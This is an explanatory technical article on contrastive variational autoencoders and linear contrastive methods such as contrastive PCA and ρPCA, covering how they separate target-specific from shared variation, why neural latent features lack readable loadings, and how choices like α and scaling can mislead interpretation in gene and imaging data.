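# Interpreting contrastive variational autoencoders: why their latent features are hard to read and how well post-hoc explanations work

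## What does a contrastive variational autoencoder do?

A contrastive variational autoencoder (cVAE) is a neural network that compares two datasets and condenses what varies in only one of them into a few numbers per sample. Two research groups independently proposed versions of it in 2018 and 2019. Biologists have since used it to study gene activity in single cells, and neuroscientists have used it to study brain scans, usually to compare patients with healthy people or treated cells with untreated ones.

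The method addresses a common problem in exploratory data analysis, where unrelated variation can hide the differences a researcher wants to study. For example, a researcher might measure the activity of thousands of genes in a group of cancer patients to find out whether the disease has subtypes. The usual first step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted combinations of measurements along which the patients differ most. *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis* (Abid, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains that the top components may reflect the patients' sex and ethnicity rather than the subtypes, because differences in sex and ethnicity probably have larger effects. In single-cell experiments, the cell cycle or a stress response can also outweigh the effect of the treatment under study, as *Modeling variable guide efficiency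 in pooled CRISPR screens with ContrastiveVI+* (2024) notes. In autism research, brains differ for many genetic and environmental reasons unrelated to autism, and scans also differ because hospitals use different machines, according to *Precision psychiatry requires disentangling disorder‐specific variation* (Aglinskas and Anzellotti, 2022). Researchers can match each patient to a similar control, but only when the factors to match are few and known.

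Contrastive analysis addresses this by adding a second dataset. Healthy people also vary in age, sex and ancestry, but not in cancer subtype. So the researcher looks for variation that is present in the patients (the target dataset) and weak or absent in the healthy people (the background dataset). The samples in the two datasets don't need to be paired, and the datasets can differ in size. Abid and colleagues used a linear method called contrastive PCA to find this variation, while the cVAE uses neural networks.

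This is a different task from telling patients and controls apart. A classifier can do that by finding a single trait that all patients share, so it may miss the differences among patients that could reveal subtypes.

### Latent variables and the training objective

The cVAE extends an older model, the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE describes each sample with a short list of latent variables, *z*, which are unmeasured quantities that help explain the measurements. For example, a cell's thousands of gene counts depend heavily on its type and whether it is about to divide. A network called the encoder takes a sample *x* and returns a distribution over plausible values of *z*, written q(z | x), which is a bell curve with a mean and a variance for each dimension. A second network, the decoder, takes a value of *z* drawn from that distribution and returns a prediction of the sample, p(x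 | z).

Training adjusts both networks so that the observed data become as probable as possible under the model. The exact probability of a sample would require adding up the contributions of every possible *z*, which is out of reach for a neural network. Weinberger (2025), in *Structured Deep Generative Models for Exploring the Single Cell Landscape*, sets out the standard way round this, which is to maximise a quantity that can never exceed the true log-probability:

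log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expression on the right is the evidence lower bound. Its first term measures reconstruction, which is how probable the decoder makes the actual sample, averaged over values of *z* from the encoder. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. Here it compares the encoder's output with a fixed prior p(z), normally a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. The penalty limits how much information *z* can carry about any one sample. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is also a KL divergence, between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of *z* given the sample, so raising the bound also tends to make the encoder more accurate.

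A model with two latent dimensions and a penalty on using them reconstructs best when they capture the largest sources of variation, so a plain VAE has the same weakness as PCA. Abid and Zou (2019), in *Contrastive Variational Autoencoder Enhances Salient Features*, give the example of photographs of skin lesions from a diverse population. The dominant latent variables will probably track skin colour, age and sex, and signs of disease may be missing or mixed into the same variables.

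### Splitting the latent variables in two

Abid and Zou's model has salient latent variables, *s*, for what varies only in the target dataset, and background latent variables, *z*, for what varies in both. (They call *z* "irrelevant", which it is only for the analysis at hand.) Both have the standard bell curve as their prior. The model assumes that the data arise as follows, where f is the decoder:

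target sample: x ~ f(x | s, z)

background sample: b ~ f(b | 0, z′)

The same decoder produces both kinds of sample. The prime only marks that a background sample has its own value of *z*. What separates the two lines is the zero: for background samples the model switches the salient variables off. One step of training then goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of target samples and a batch of background samples.
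2. Each target sample passes through two encoders, one for *s* and one for *z*, and the decoder reconstructs the sample from both results joined together.
3. For each background sample the program keeps only *z*, fills the places reserved for *s* with zeros, and passes this to the same decoder.
4. The program adjusts all three networks to raise the sum of two lower bounds, one for each dataset.

The bounds are the VAE's bound with the salient variables put in or left out:

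log p(x) ≥ E[log f(x | s, z)] − KL(q(s | x) ‖ p(s)) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

log p(b) ≥ E[log f(b | 0, z)] − KL(q(z | b) ‖ p(z))

No one specifies which features belong to the disease and which to age. The division comes from setting *s* to zero for background samples. The decoder then has to rebuild those samples from *z* alone, so *z* has to carry whatever varies among them, and *s* is left free for what the target samples have in addition. The objective encourages this division but doesn't guarantee it, and variation that ends up in the wrong set of features is called leakage.

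Abid and Zou found that results improved when they added a third term, the total correlation, which is meant to push *s* and *z* towards independence in the target data:

TC = −KL(q(s, z | x) ‖ q(s | x) · q(z | x))

It is zero when the two are independent and negative otherwise. Because it is hard to compute on small batches, a classifier trained alongside the other networks estimates it. The classifier learns to tell real pairs of *s* and *z* from shuffled ones, and how well it does so gives the estimate. Plain logistic regression is an odd choice for this classifier, because shuffling leaves the average of every variable unchanged and a logistic regression on the raw values can only separate groups whose averages differ. So it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from independence.

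Severson, Ghosh and Ng (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning with Contrastive Latent Variable Models*, arrived at nearly the same construction at about the same time, with Parkinson's disease as their example: patients differ partly because of the disease and partly because they are ageing. Their basic model is linear, and it shows most clearly why the idea can work. With *t* as their symbol for the salient variables, it reads:

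target: x = Sz + Wt + μₓ + ε

background: y = Sz + μᵧ + ε

S and W are matrices of fixed weights, the μ terms are the averages of each dataset, and ε is noise with variance σ². The covariance of the background data is therefore SSᵀ + σ²I, and that of the target data is the same plus WWᵀ. W must account for any covariance the target data has beyond that of the background. Severson and colleagues also give a variant that replaces the matrices with neural networks and differs from a cVAE only in details. That variant no longer has a simple sum of two covariances to inspect.

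The descendant biologists use most is probably contrastiveVI, which Weinberger and colleagues developed for single-cell RNA sequencing, a technique that counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. It keeps the split into *s* and *z*, the shared decoder and the zeros for background cells, but changes the form of the decoder's prediction. RNA counts vary more than simple counting statistics allow, the total count per cell depends heavily on technical factors, and some active genes show up as zero. The decoder therefore returns the parameters of a zero-inflated negative binomial, a distribution over counts that allows for extra spread and extra zeros. It also receives each cell's total count and experimental batch as inputs, which keeps known technical differences out of both sets of latent variables. The model is now part of scvi-tools, an open-source library for single-cell analysis.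 The library's guide, *contrastiveVI*, also describes an optional penalty against leakage.

Work on images has moved to larger generators. *SAGE* (2026) trains a common encoder and a salient encoder on top of a frozen, pre-trained image autoencoder, and cites related methods built on two families of image generator, StyleGAN and diffusion models. These methods still separate shared factors from target-specific ones, and the only label they need is which dataset each image came from.

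### The digits-on-grass test

Abid and Zou's main experiment uses a dataset they call Grassy-MNIST. They laid handwritten 0s, 1s and 2s from MNIST over greyscale photographs of grass cropped to 28 by 28 pixels. The grass had twice the amplitude of the digits, so it dominated the images. The background dataset contained other photographs of grass, without digits. An analyst who did not know about the digits should be able to discover them by comparing the two datasets.

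Abid and Zou evaluated the result with the silhouette score, which measures how closely samples with the same label group together. For one sample, let *a* be its average distance to the samples with its own label and *b* its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over all samples, and it runs from −1 to 1. A plain VAE with two latent dimensions scored 0.009, so the digits were thoroughly mixed. A cVAE with two salient and two background dimensions scored 0.337 in its salient space. These scores come from the runs they plotted, and they report that the pattern held when they repeated the experiment ten times. The cVAE's extra dimensions do not explain the difference, because a plain VAE with four latent dimensions did not separate the digits in any of them either.

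They found a similar gap on real data. The target was blood cells from a leukaemia patient before and after a transplant, and the background was blood cells from healthy people, processed on the same equipment. The plain VAE scored 0.012 at separating the cells by transplant status, and the cVAE scored 0.227. When they removed the grass from the digit images, the plain VAE did slightly better than the cVAE, so the cVAE's advantage depends on having something to subtract.

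A score of 0.337 means the clusters still overlap a good deal. The test is also easy in some respects, because the background contains exactly the nuisance found in the target and nothing else. Abid and colleagues had already separated 0s from 1s on grass with a linear method. Hawke, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran six contrastive methods on that version of the task for their review, *Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, and all six separated the digits reasonably well. The task can therefore show that contrast helps, but it is less useful for showing that a neural network is needed.

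The silhouette score measures whether samples cluster correctly, not whether anyone can say what a latent dimension means. It depends only on distances between points, so rotating the two-dimensional salient space would leave the score unchanged, even though both axes would then represent something else. The labels also came from outside the model, since Abid and Zou knew which digit was in each picture. A researcher searching for disease subtypes would still have to find out what each cluster represented. With pictures, one can often do this by looking, which isn't possible with a table of gene counts. For example, Abid and Zou trained a cVAE on photographs of celebrities with glasses, against celebrities without, then generated faces from different salient values and judged that one dimension "seems to deal with" the direction of the glasses.

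### What counts as salient depends on the background

A salient variable holds variation that the background dataset lacks, and the researcher chooses the background. "Salient" here does not mean important, because the model does not measure importance.

One of Abid and colleagues' examples shows why the choice of background matters. In genetic data from people in five Mexican states, ordinary PCA sorted people by their proportions of European and Native American ancestry, which hid the regional differences. Contrastive PCA removed this ancestry variation by using a background of people from Mexico and Europe, in which it dominates, and people from the same state moved closer together. A researcher studying European and Native American ancestry who used the same background would have removed the variation they wanted to study. The same mistake is possible with a cVAE, and according to the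 scvi-tools guide, contrastiveVI's salient space can be interpreted only relative to the background supplied.

The opposite error is to include too much in the salient features. If the patients in a study take a drug in varying doses and the controls take none, the effects of the dose will count as salient, even if they are unrelated to the disease. If the controls are all young, the effects of old age will also count as salient. The training objective provides no way to separate these effects from those of the disease.

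Hawke and colleagues describe two statistical checks. The first, BasCoD, tests whether a candidate background has variation that the target lacks, in which case the researcher should drop it. In a linear model, BasCoD tests whether every direction of variation in the background lies within the space spanned by the target's directions. A cVAE has no such directions to compare, so BasCoD approximates the test by regressing the data on the latent variables. A background that already contains the disease variation would pass this check, because all of its variation also occurs in the target. The second check, contrastive dimension estimation, can detect this problem by testing whether the target has any directions of variation that the background lacks. So far it exists only for linear models, and Hawke and colleagues regard extending it to curved structure, which cVAEs are designed to model,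 as an open problem.

Abid and Zou are less worried about the background. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the grass photographs used as background and saw no significant loss of performance. To their surprise, mixing some target images into the background did not seem to hurt performance either, although mixing plain grass images into the target did. But random noise has no structure, and a real control group tends to differ from the patients in structured ways, such as age or the hospital where the scan took place. I don't think these results justify carelessness about controls, and the scvi-tools guide lists the need for a suitable background among the model's limitations.

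### Two confusions of name

Contrastive analysis differs from the better-known contrastive learning, in which a network sees pairs of samples and learns to place similar ones close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The pairs often come from altering a single sample, for example by cropping a photograph in two ways. A cVAE contrasts whole datasets and uses no pairs. Hawke and colleagues report that practitioners confuse the two techniques. Published terminology adds to the confusion, since Abid and Zou's abstract calls their approach "contrastive learning".

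The abbreviation "CVAE" very often stands for the conditional variational autoencoder, which gives the encoder and decoder extra information about each sample. In *Conditional Variational Autoencoder for Functional Connectivity Analysis of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Sidulova and Park (2023) supply age, sex and diagnosis. Aglinskas and Anzellotti also study autism using scans from the public ABIDE I collection, but they use "CVAE" to mean the contrastive model. A conditional model can only account for factors that somebody has measured and entered, while a contrastive model needs only a label for which dataset each sample belongs to and can remove shared variation that nobody has identified. A model can be both contrastive and conditional, as contrastiveVI is when it takes the experimental batch as an input.

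### What a user may want explained

In one of Weinberger's experiments with contrastiveVI, the target dataset held cells from 24 cancer cell lines treated with idasanutlin, a drug that activates the tumour-suppressing protein p53. The background dataset held cells from the same lines treated with an inactive control compound. In the salient space, cells with a working copy of TP53, the gene for p53, separated from cells with a mutated copy, as expected, because the drug has no effect without working p53. But the responding cell lines also separated from one another, which still had to be explained.

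An explanation could mean at least three things here, the most basic being which input features are involved. Weinberger ran a separate tool that ranks genes by how closely their activity follows the layout of the cells in the salient space. The top-ranked genes included TP53I3, CDKN1A, FDXR and SUGCT.

A user will also want to know whether each feature goes up or down. A gene that the drug switches on and one that it switches off can matter equally to a latent variable, and a list of genes does not distinguish them. In this case the drug raised the activity of the genes, but SUGCT went up in only some of the responding cell lines, so labeling it as increased would have been wrong for the others.

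Interpreting the pattern required knowledge from outside the model. Weinberger recognised from earlier biology that the listed genes were members or known targets of the p53 pathway, which fits how idasanutlin works. For a drug with an unknown mechanism, the same analysis could have returned a similar list of genes with their directions, and the researcher would still have had to work out what the genes had in common.

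## Why can a linear component be read directly when a neural latent variable cannot?

A linear component can be read directly because it is a weighted sum of the input features, and its weights, or loadings, are the same for every sample. In a neural decoder, no single weight connects a latent variable to a feature, and the same change in a latent variable can affect two samples differently. Weinberger needed a separate tool to find the genes behind contrastiveVI's salient space, because the model contains no list of genes for each latent variable. Even easily read loadings can describe the wrong thing, however.

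### What a loading provides

Contrastive PCA is the simplest case. Let C_T and C_B be the covariance matrices of the target and background datasets, which list the variance of each feature on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. A direction v is a list of weights, one per feature, whose squares add up to 1. Along v the target data have variance vᵀC_T v and the background data have variance vᵀC_B v. Abid and colleagues look for the v that maximises

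vᵀC_T v − α vᵀC_B v = vᵀ(C_T − αC_B)v

The number α ≥ 0 sets how heavily background variance counts against a direction. The first component is the eigenvector of C_T − αC_B with the largest eigenvalue, and the next eigenvectors, all at right angles to one another, are the later components. At α = 0 the method is ordinary PCA on the target data, and at very large α it selects only directions along which the background hardly varies.

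Suppose there are three features, with these covariance matrices (each inner bracket is a row):

C_T = [[9, 0, 0], [0, 3, 2], [0, 2, 3]]

C_B = [[9, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]]

Feature 1 varies a great deal, and equally, in both datasets, as age might. Features 2 and 3 vary more in the target than in the background, and only in the target do they rise and fall together. Ordinary PCA on the target data gives eigenvalues of 9, 5 and 1, and its top component is feature 1 alone. With α = 1, contrastive PCA works on the difference of the two matrices:

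C_T − C_B = [[0, 0, 0], [0, 2, 2], [0, 2, 2]]

Its largest eigenvalue is 4, and the corresponding component has loadings (0, 0.71, 0.71). A sample's score on this component is 0.71 times feature 2 plus 0.71 times feature 3, with each feature measured from its average.

A linear component with weights (0, 0.71, 0.71) can be interpreted without seeing the data. Feature 1 has no effect on the score, and features 2 and 3 affect it equally and in the same direction. (Only the relative signs matter, since (0, −0.71, −0.71) is the same component.) Raising feature 2 by one unit raises the score by 0.71 in every sample, whatever the values of the other features. The same weights apply in reconstruction, where raising the score by one unit raises the reconstructed values of features 2 and 3 by 0.71 each, whatever the sample's scores on the other components. Because the components' contributions add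 up, an analyst can interpret one without knowing the rest.

When the data are images, a linear component's loadings can be displayed as an image. Abid and colleagues applied ordinary PCA to images of 0s and 1s on grass, and the first component gave most weight to pixels around the edge, where there is only grass. The first contrastive component had positive weights where the 1s lie, negative weights where the 0s lie, and weights near zero elsewhere. Loadings are harder to interpret for gene data, where someone could read a list of 2,000 non-zero weights and still not have an explanation. Hawke and colleagues point out that a heatmap of a component's loadings, with a gene name on each row, describes the component without giving a principled account of which genes or pathways matter most.

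### What changes when the decoder is a neural network

In Severson and colleagues' linear model, each column of the matrix W holds the loadings of one salient variable. Compare a very small nonlinear decoder with one salient variable s, one background variable z and two features:

x₁ = ReLU(s + z)

x₂ = ReLU(s − z)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard building block of neural networks. It returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Now take three patients who all have s = 1 but differ in z, and raise s slightly for each of them:

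| z | Decoded features (x₁, x₂) | Change in x₁ per unit of s | Change in x₂ per unit of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | (0, 3) | 0 | 1 |

The two right-hand columns contain entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of the decoder's partial derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which feature i changes when latent variable j rises and the others stay fixed. A linear decoder's Jacobian is the same everywhere and equals the loading matrix. But in this example, the column for s is (1, 1) for one patient, (1, 0) for another and (0, 1) for the third.

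So the effect of s varies from sample to sample, and it can also vary within one sample. For the patient with z = 2, feature 2 stays at zero until s passes 2 and then rises. The Jacobian describes the effect of small changes from the current position and can poorly predict the effect of large ones.

The effect also depends on z, which is a problem in a contrastive model because z is what the analyst wanted to set aside. Making s and z statistically independent, as Abid and Zou's total correlation term encourages, does not remove this dependence, because it comes from how the decoder combines s and z, not from how their values occur together across samples. The table would be the same even if s and z were drawn by two separate coin tosses.

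This leaves no single table of weights for the whole dataset. One can still make one by averaging, and Hawke and colleagues describe a version of this: where a cVAE has no well-defined loading matrix, a linear regression of the data on the latent variables can stand in for it. If s and z both follow the standard bell curve, that regression gives s a weight of 0.5 on each of the two features, which is not the effect in any of the three patients. It can go more badly wrong than that. Add a third feature to the decoder:

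x₃ = ReLU(s + z) − ReLU(s − z)

Raising s leaves feature 3 unchanged in the patient with z = 0, increases it in the patient with z = 2 and decreases it in the patient with z = −2. The increases and decreases cancel, so the regression weight is zero, and an analyst reading the table would conclude that the salient variable is unrelated to feature 3.

Some of this difficulty comes from the biology. A drug may affect a gene in some cells and not in others, as idasanutlin did with SUGCT, and then any single weight for that gene would be false. A neural decoder can represent an effect of s that depends on z, while a linear decoder with purely additive effects cannot. That flexibility is also why the neural decoder has no loadings. Some neural contrastive models keep a linear decoder so that they still have a table of loadings.

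In PCA, the same loadings convert features into a score and the score back into features. A cVAE uses a separate encoder and decoder, so the features that change s in the encoder may differ from those that s changes in the decoder. Gradient-based attribution methods usually start from the encoder's derivatives, which vary between samples, so the attributions vary too. Rotating the latent axes also changes the columns of the Jacobian, which raises the separate question of whether the axes mean anything.

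### Setting a latent variable to zero

In a linear model, setting a latent variable to zero removes its contribution. In x = Sz + Wt + μ, setting z = 0 deletes the term Sz and leaves the rest unchanged. Abid and Zou use the same operation on a cVAE to remove the grass from an image. They encode the image, keep s, replace z with zeros and decode the result. They also generate new digits without grass by varying s with z held at zero.

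Abid and Zou point out that setting z to zero in a neural network does not, in general, remove its influence, because a network can turn an input of zero into a nonzero output. The usual cause is the biases, constants that each unit adds to its inputs. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(s + z + 3) returns 3 when s and z are both zero. For the denoising experiments, Abid and Zou therefore fixed all the biases at zero in both encoders and in the decoder. With ReLU units and no biases, an input of zeros always gives an output of zeros.

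The guarantee covers only the case in which all the latent variables are zero, but denoising sets only z to zero. The small decoder above has no biases, so it meets Abid and Zou's condition. Take the patient with s = 1 and z = 2, whose decoded features are (3, 0). Setting z to zero gives (1, 1). Another way to remove the background is to decode it with s = 0 and z = 2, which gives (2, 0), and subtract this from the original, which gives (1, 0). In a linear model, the two procedures always give the same result, apart from the constant μ. Here they give different values for feature 2, so removing the biases does not settle whether that feature belongs to the salient part.

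Removing the biases also limits what the network can represent, because doubling every latent variable in a ReLU decoder then exactly doubles the output. That may suit images in which brightness varies, but there is no reason to expect gene activity or brain anatomy to scale this way. We can see that the cleaned digits look like digits, but we have no such visual check for a "denoised" cell.

### Legible loadings that answer the wrong question

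Linear methods can still mislead, because the loadings in contrastive PCA depend on α, which the analyst chooses. In the three-feature example, the eigenvalue is 9 − 9α for feature 1 and 5 − α for features 2 and 3 together, so feature 1 has the larger eigenvalue whenever α is below 0.5. An analyst who chose 0.3 would get the loadings (1, 0, 0), which are as easy to read as (0, 0.71, 0.71), and might report that feature 1 distinguishes the patients.

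de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, show this happening with photographs of faces. Their target dataset contained happy and angry faces, and the background dataset contained neutral faces of the same people. The variation special to the target should therefore be facial expression. They ran contrastive PCA with its automatic procedure for choosing α, which offered two values. With α = 0.2 the faces formed two clean clusters, but the clusters corresponded to skin colour, which can't differ between the datasets when the same people appear in both. With α = 1.7 the loadings picked out the eyebrows and the region around the mouth and nose, and the first component separated happy faces from angry ones.

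The clusters were cleaner at α = 0.2, which was the wrong value. Without labels for the facial expressions, a reasonable person would have picked it, and pictures of the loadings would have done little to reveal the mistake because they looked like faces.

In partial defence, Abid and colleagues prove that as α varies, contrastive PCA finds every direction for which no other direction has both more target variance and less background variance. Different values of α may reveal different real patterns, so their program tries 40 values between 0.1 and 1000, groups similar results and shows the user one from each group. They also say that the method provides no measure of statistical significance and that its patterns need further testing. This approach works for exploration when the user can recognise a good answer, but it is less useful to someone looking for a disease subtype that nobody has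 described.

*Phenotypic subtyping via contrastive learning* (2023) points out that letting α go to infinity requires a direction along which the background does not vary. If there are at least as many background samples as features, and the data contain independent noise, no such direction exists and the only solution is a vector of zeros.

Setting α to 1 cancels shared variation exactly if it is equally strong in both datasets, but De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the need for other values to limited data. The error in an estimated variance grows with the variance itself, and is typically about 4.5 per cent of it for 1,000 samples of normally distributed data. The estimate for a feature with a variance of 100 will be off by about 4.5 in each dataset, which can easily hide a real difference in a feature whose whole variance is 1. Subtraction therefore favours high-variance directions,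 whether or not they differ between the datasets, and an α above 1 counteracts this.

In a simulation with 100 dimensions, de Oliveira and colleagues hid extra variation in dimensions 71 and 72 of one dataset and dimensions 81 and 82 of the other. Plain subtraction found these dimensions with 100,000 samples but failed with 1,000, although contrastive PCA still recovered dimensions 71 and 72 at α = 2. In a second simulation, α = 2.6 worked but 2.2 and 3.0 did not. An α above 1 also gave the highest-variance dimensions negative eigenvalues, even though these dimensions were the same in both datasets. Users commonly take a negative eigenvalue to mean that a pattern is stronger in the background.

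### Dividing instead of subtracting

Generalized contrastive PCA, de Oliveira and colleagues' alternative, removes α by looking at relative differences in variance. One version maximises

vᵀ(C_T − C_B)v / vᵀ(C_T + C_B)v

The result runs from −1, for a direction that varies only in the background, to 1, for a direction that varies only in the target. The sampling error and the denominator both grow with the variance, so high-variance directions lose their advantage. In the three-feature example, feature 1 scores (9 − 9)/(9 + 9) = 0, while the direction (0, 0.71, 0.71) scores (5 − 1)/(5 + 1) = 0.67. Other versions divide by the background variance alone, and one recovered facial expression from the photographs with no parameters to tune.

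The method also worked on recordings from the hippocampus of rats that had run along a track. After such a task, hippocampal neurons partly repeat their activity from the task. De Oliveira and colleagues contrasted recordings from after the task with recordings from before it, without giving the method any information about the task itself. When they projected activity from the runs onto the resulting components, the start of the track, its end and the site of an unpleasant air puff occupied separate regions. Contrastive PCA found a similar layout at α = 1.43, but only when they set the number of components to two. With 48 components, the automatic procedure proposed values of α that did not reveal this layout, so the number of components was in effect a second setting to tune.

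Division breaks down for directions with no variance in the denominator, so the software leaves them out. Such directions always occur when there are fewer cells than genes. Division also means that the components are no longer at right angles in the original features, though De Oliveira and colleagues provide versions that force them to be.

*Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition* (Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi, 2025), a formal comment on de Oliveira and colleagues' paper, identifies the core of their method as a generalised eigenvalue problem, Ax = λBx, which standard software has long been able to solve. De Oliveira and colleagues solve M⁻¹AM⁻¹u = λu, where A = C_T − C_B, B = C_T + C_B and M is the square root of B. Substituting u = Mx and multiplying by M gives Ax = λBx. (The comment's printed derivation uses one letter for both B and its square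 root, so the last step looks wrong, but the result holds.) Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates labelled groups, solves the same type of problem, as do several methods for cleaning up brain recordings.

In their *Response to comment on "Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets"* (2025), de Oliveira and Sjulson accept the equivalence but dispute Woller and colleagues' claim that the method is supervised because someone has to label the samples as target or background. They argue that a supervised method learns from examples of the desired output, and here the output is not the label. The original paper illustrates the difference by comparing a university basketball team with the general public. Discriminant analysis would probably return height, because the team is taller. Generalized contrastive PCA would be more likely to return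 age and education, which vary a lot among the public and very little within the team.

The disagreement about whether components should be orthogonal matters more for reading loadings. When components have to be orthogonal, each one depends on those extracted before it, so Woller and colleagues find later ones hard to interpret independently. This qualifies the claim that a linear component stands alone, because its direction may depend on the other components even though its contribution to a sample simply adds to theirs. De Oliveira and Sjulson recommend non-orthogonal components for studying individual patterns and orthogonal ones for compressing data.

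In *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis I*, Carilli, Jackson and Pachter (2025) go back to the plain ratio of target variance to background variance, vᵀC_T v / vᵀC_B v. They call their method ρPCA because expressions of this form are Rayleigh quotients. They show that the contrastive PCA objective is a rough approximation to this ratio. If the division is replaced with the first terms of a Taylor series, and the target variance is assumed to be nearly constant around the best direction, the result is a subtraction with a parameter α, which on their account is a by-product of the approximation.

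The three versions of generalized contrastive PCA score a direction as r, r − 1 and (r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is the ratio of its variance in the target to its variance in the background. All three scores increase with r, so without the orthogonality constraint they should rank directions identically. Carilli and colleagues treat the first two as equivalent but fault the third for lacking monotonicity, the property that more target variance or less background variance never lowers the score. That objection seems mistaken, since the third score also increases with r.

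Carilli and colleagues make the stronger claim that ρPCA can succeed where contrastive PCA fails at every α. They support it with a simulation in 30 dimensions, in which the two datasets share two directions of variation and the target has one more. The standard software returned results for α = 0, 0.28, 5.99 and 129.15, which they judged unsatisfactory. But none of these values is near 1, and α = 1 should cancel the shared variation if it is equally strong in both datasets. The simulation is therefore good evidence against the automatic choice of α, but weaker evidence against subtraction.

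### Reading the loadings of real genes

Hundreds of small weights are hard to interpret, so de Oliveira and colleagues also built a sparse version, which adds a penalty that pushes small loadings to exactly zero. They tested it on insulin-producing beta cells from people with type II diabetes, using cells from healthy people as the background. Linear discriminant analysis could not separate the two sets of cells, which suggests that their average gene activity was similar. Ordinary sparse PCA, run on each set separately, gave similar loadings for both (a correlation of 0.41), so it mostly described variation that healthy cells also have. In the space of the first two sparse contrastive components, the diabetic cells, unlike the healthy cells, formed two clusters, with cells from different people in different clusters.

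De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the clusters may reflect different forms of the disease. But people also differ in other ways, such as age and medication, and the method can't identify which difference is responsible. The list of genes is suggestive but not decisive. De Oliveira and colleagues name eight genes in the contrastive top 20 with earlier links to diabetes, and six in the top 20 from ordinary sparse PCA. Only one gene, DDIT3, is on both lists. The most striking of the eight are TMEM176A and TMEM176B, because laboratory experiments had shown that they affect beta-cell function, though those experiments came from the same study as the cells. The ranking combined the loadings across components into a single magnitude, which drops their signs.

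Hawke and colleagues warn that sparse solutions may lose subtle but meaningful patterns. They also describe an alternative, contrastive CUR, that doesn't use weighted sums. It measures how strongly each feature influences the leading components of the target, divides this by the feature's influence in the background, and keeps the features with the highest ratios. The output is a short list of actual genes.

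Carilli and colleagues' main biological example shows how easily a loading can be misread. They compared nearly 48,000 cell nuclei from the kidneys of four female mice with about 42,000 from four males, using the males as background. The gene with the largest loading on the first component was Acsm2. Its activity varies more in females than in males in one type of kidney cell, but it is lower in females on average. A contrastive loading describes variation, so it would be a mistake to read Acsm2's large loading as higher activity in females.

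How the data are scaled also affects what a component means. Carilli and colleagues scaled every gene to a variance of 1 in each sex separately, so no single gene can vary more in one sex than in the other across all the cells. The method can still detect differences in which genes vary together. In their methods, they accordingly describe the results as modules of correlated genes, but elsewhere they describe the components as picking out genes that are variable mainly in females.

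A gene with a large loading may have nothing to do with the pattern. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* (2026) gives an example from brain imaging. Suppose one brain connection equals the behaviour of interest minus some noise, and a second connection equals that noise. Adding the two predicts the behaviour perfectly, so both get a weight of 1, although the second is unrelated to the behaviour and only cancels the noise in the first.

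The same thing can happen in contrastive analysis when the method maximises the ratio of target to background variance. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1.25 in the background, with a covariance of 1. The target differs only in that feature 1 has a variance of 2.25, so all the additional variation is in feature 1. The direction with the highest ratio nevertheless gives features 1 and 2 weights in the proportion 1 to −0.8, because subtracting feature 2 removes much of the variation the two features share. Contrastive PCA with α = 1 would return feature 1 alone.

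The usual remedy is the Haufe transformation, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the component's score. In this example the covariance for feature 2 is 1 × 1 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 0, so the misleading weight disappears. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* (2024) makes the same distinction between filters, which are used to compute a component, and patterns, which show what the component looks like in the data. In ordinary and contrastive PCA, one list of weights serves as both filter and pattern for reconstruction. When the components are not orthogonal, the filter and pattern are separate lists, and readers have to guess the pattern if researchers publish only the filter.

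### When the covariance is not enough

All these linear methods use only variances and covariances. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, argue that PCA's simple pictures can mislead when the data don't fit its assumptions. They illustrate this with three sets of points that have identical principal components: a bell-shaped cloud, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA captures all the structure in the bell-shaped cloud. For the dinosaur, it gives two perpendicular directions but doesn't show that the figure is a single bent line.

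PCA can also produce patterns that don't exist in the process that generated the data. Shinn showed that PCA returns wave-like components when the data are smooth in time or space, even if nothing oscillates. Most brain recordings are smooth, so a researcher could mistake these waves for a rhythm. In a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording recommend more flexible models, which they think can sometimes be easier to interpret because they fit the structure of the data better. They don't think flexibility fully solves the problem. A method called jPCA, which looks for rotating activity in groups of neurons, has found rotations where there were none.

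Linear contrastive methods also miss differences that leave the covariance unchanged. Suppose the background samples form a round cloud and the target samples form a ring, with the same variance in every direction. The two covariance matrices are then identical. Subtracting them with α = 1 gives zero, every ratio of target to background variance is 1, and a linear method finds no difference between datasets that look clearly different on a plot. A cVAE can in principle represent the ring.

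A linear method can model structure in time or across tissue and still keep its loadings. Jackson, Carilli and Pachter (2026), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II*, extend ρPCA to both kinds of data. For data over time, each component is a curve with a weight for every moment. They applied this to blood samples from 23 people who had received two doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, with the first dose as background. For a set of 86 antiviral genes, the main curve peaked right after the injection, in line with the original study's finding that the second dose produced a sharper and earlier response. For tissue, they gave more influence to covariance between neighbouring locations. In a sample of colorectal cancer, the first component distinguished tumour from other tissue and still had one weight per gene. Because these extensions are linear, they would not find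 the ring.

*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) proves that, for one class of artificial data, a nonlinear autoencoder recovers latent structure that PCA cannot detect. The proof covers networks with a single neuron and a specific kind of dependence between features, and it does not cover contrastive models. The linear autoencoders in the paper reconstructed new data more accurately than the nonlinear ones but missed the latent structure altogether, so a lower reconstruction error is not a safe reason to choose a linear model, which is easier to read, over a cVAE.

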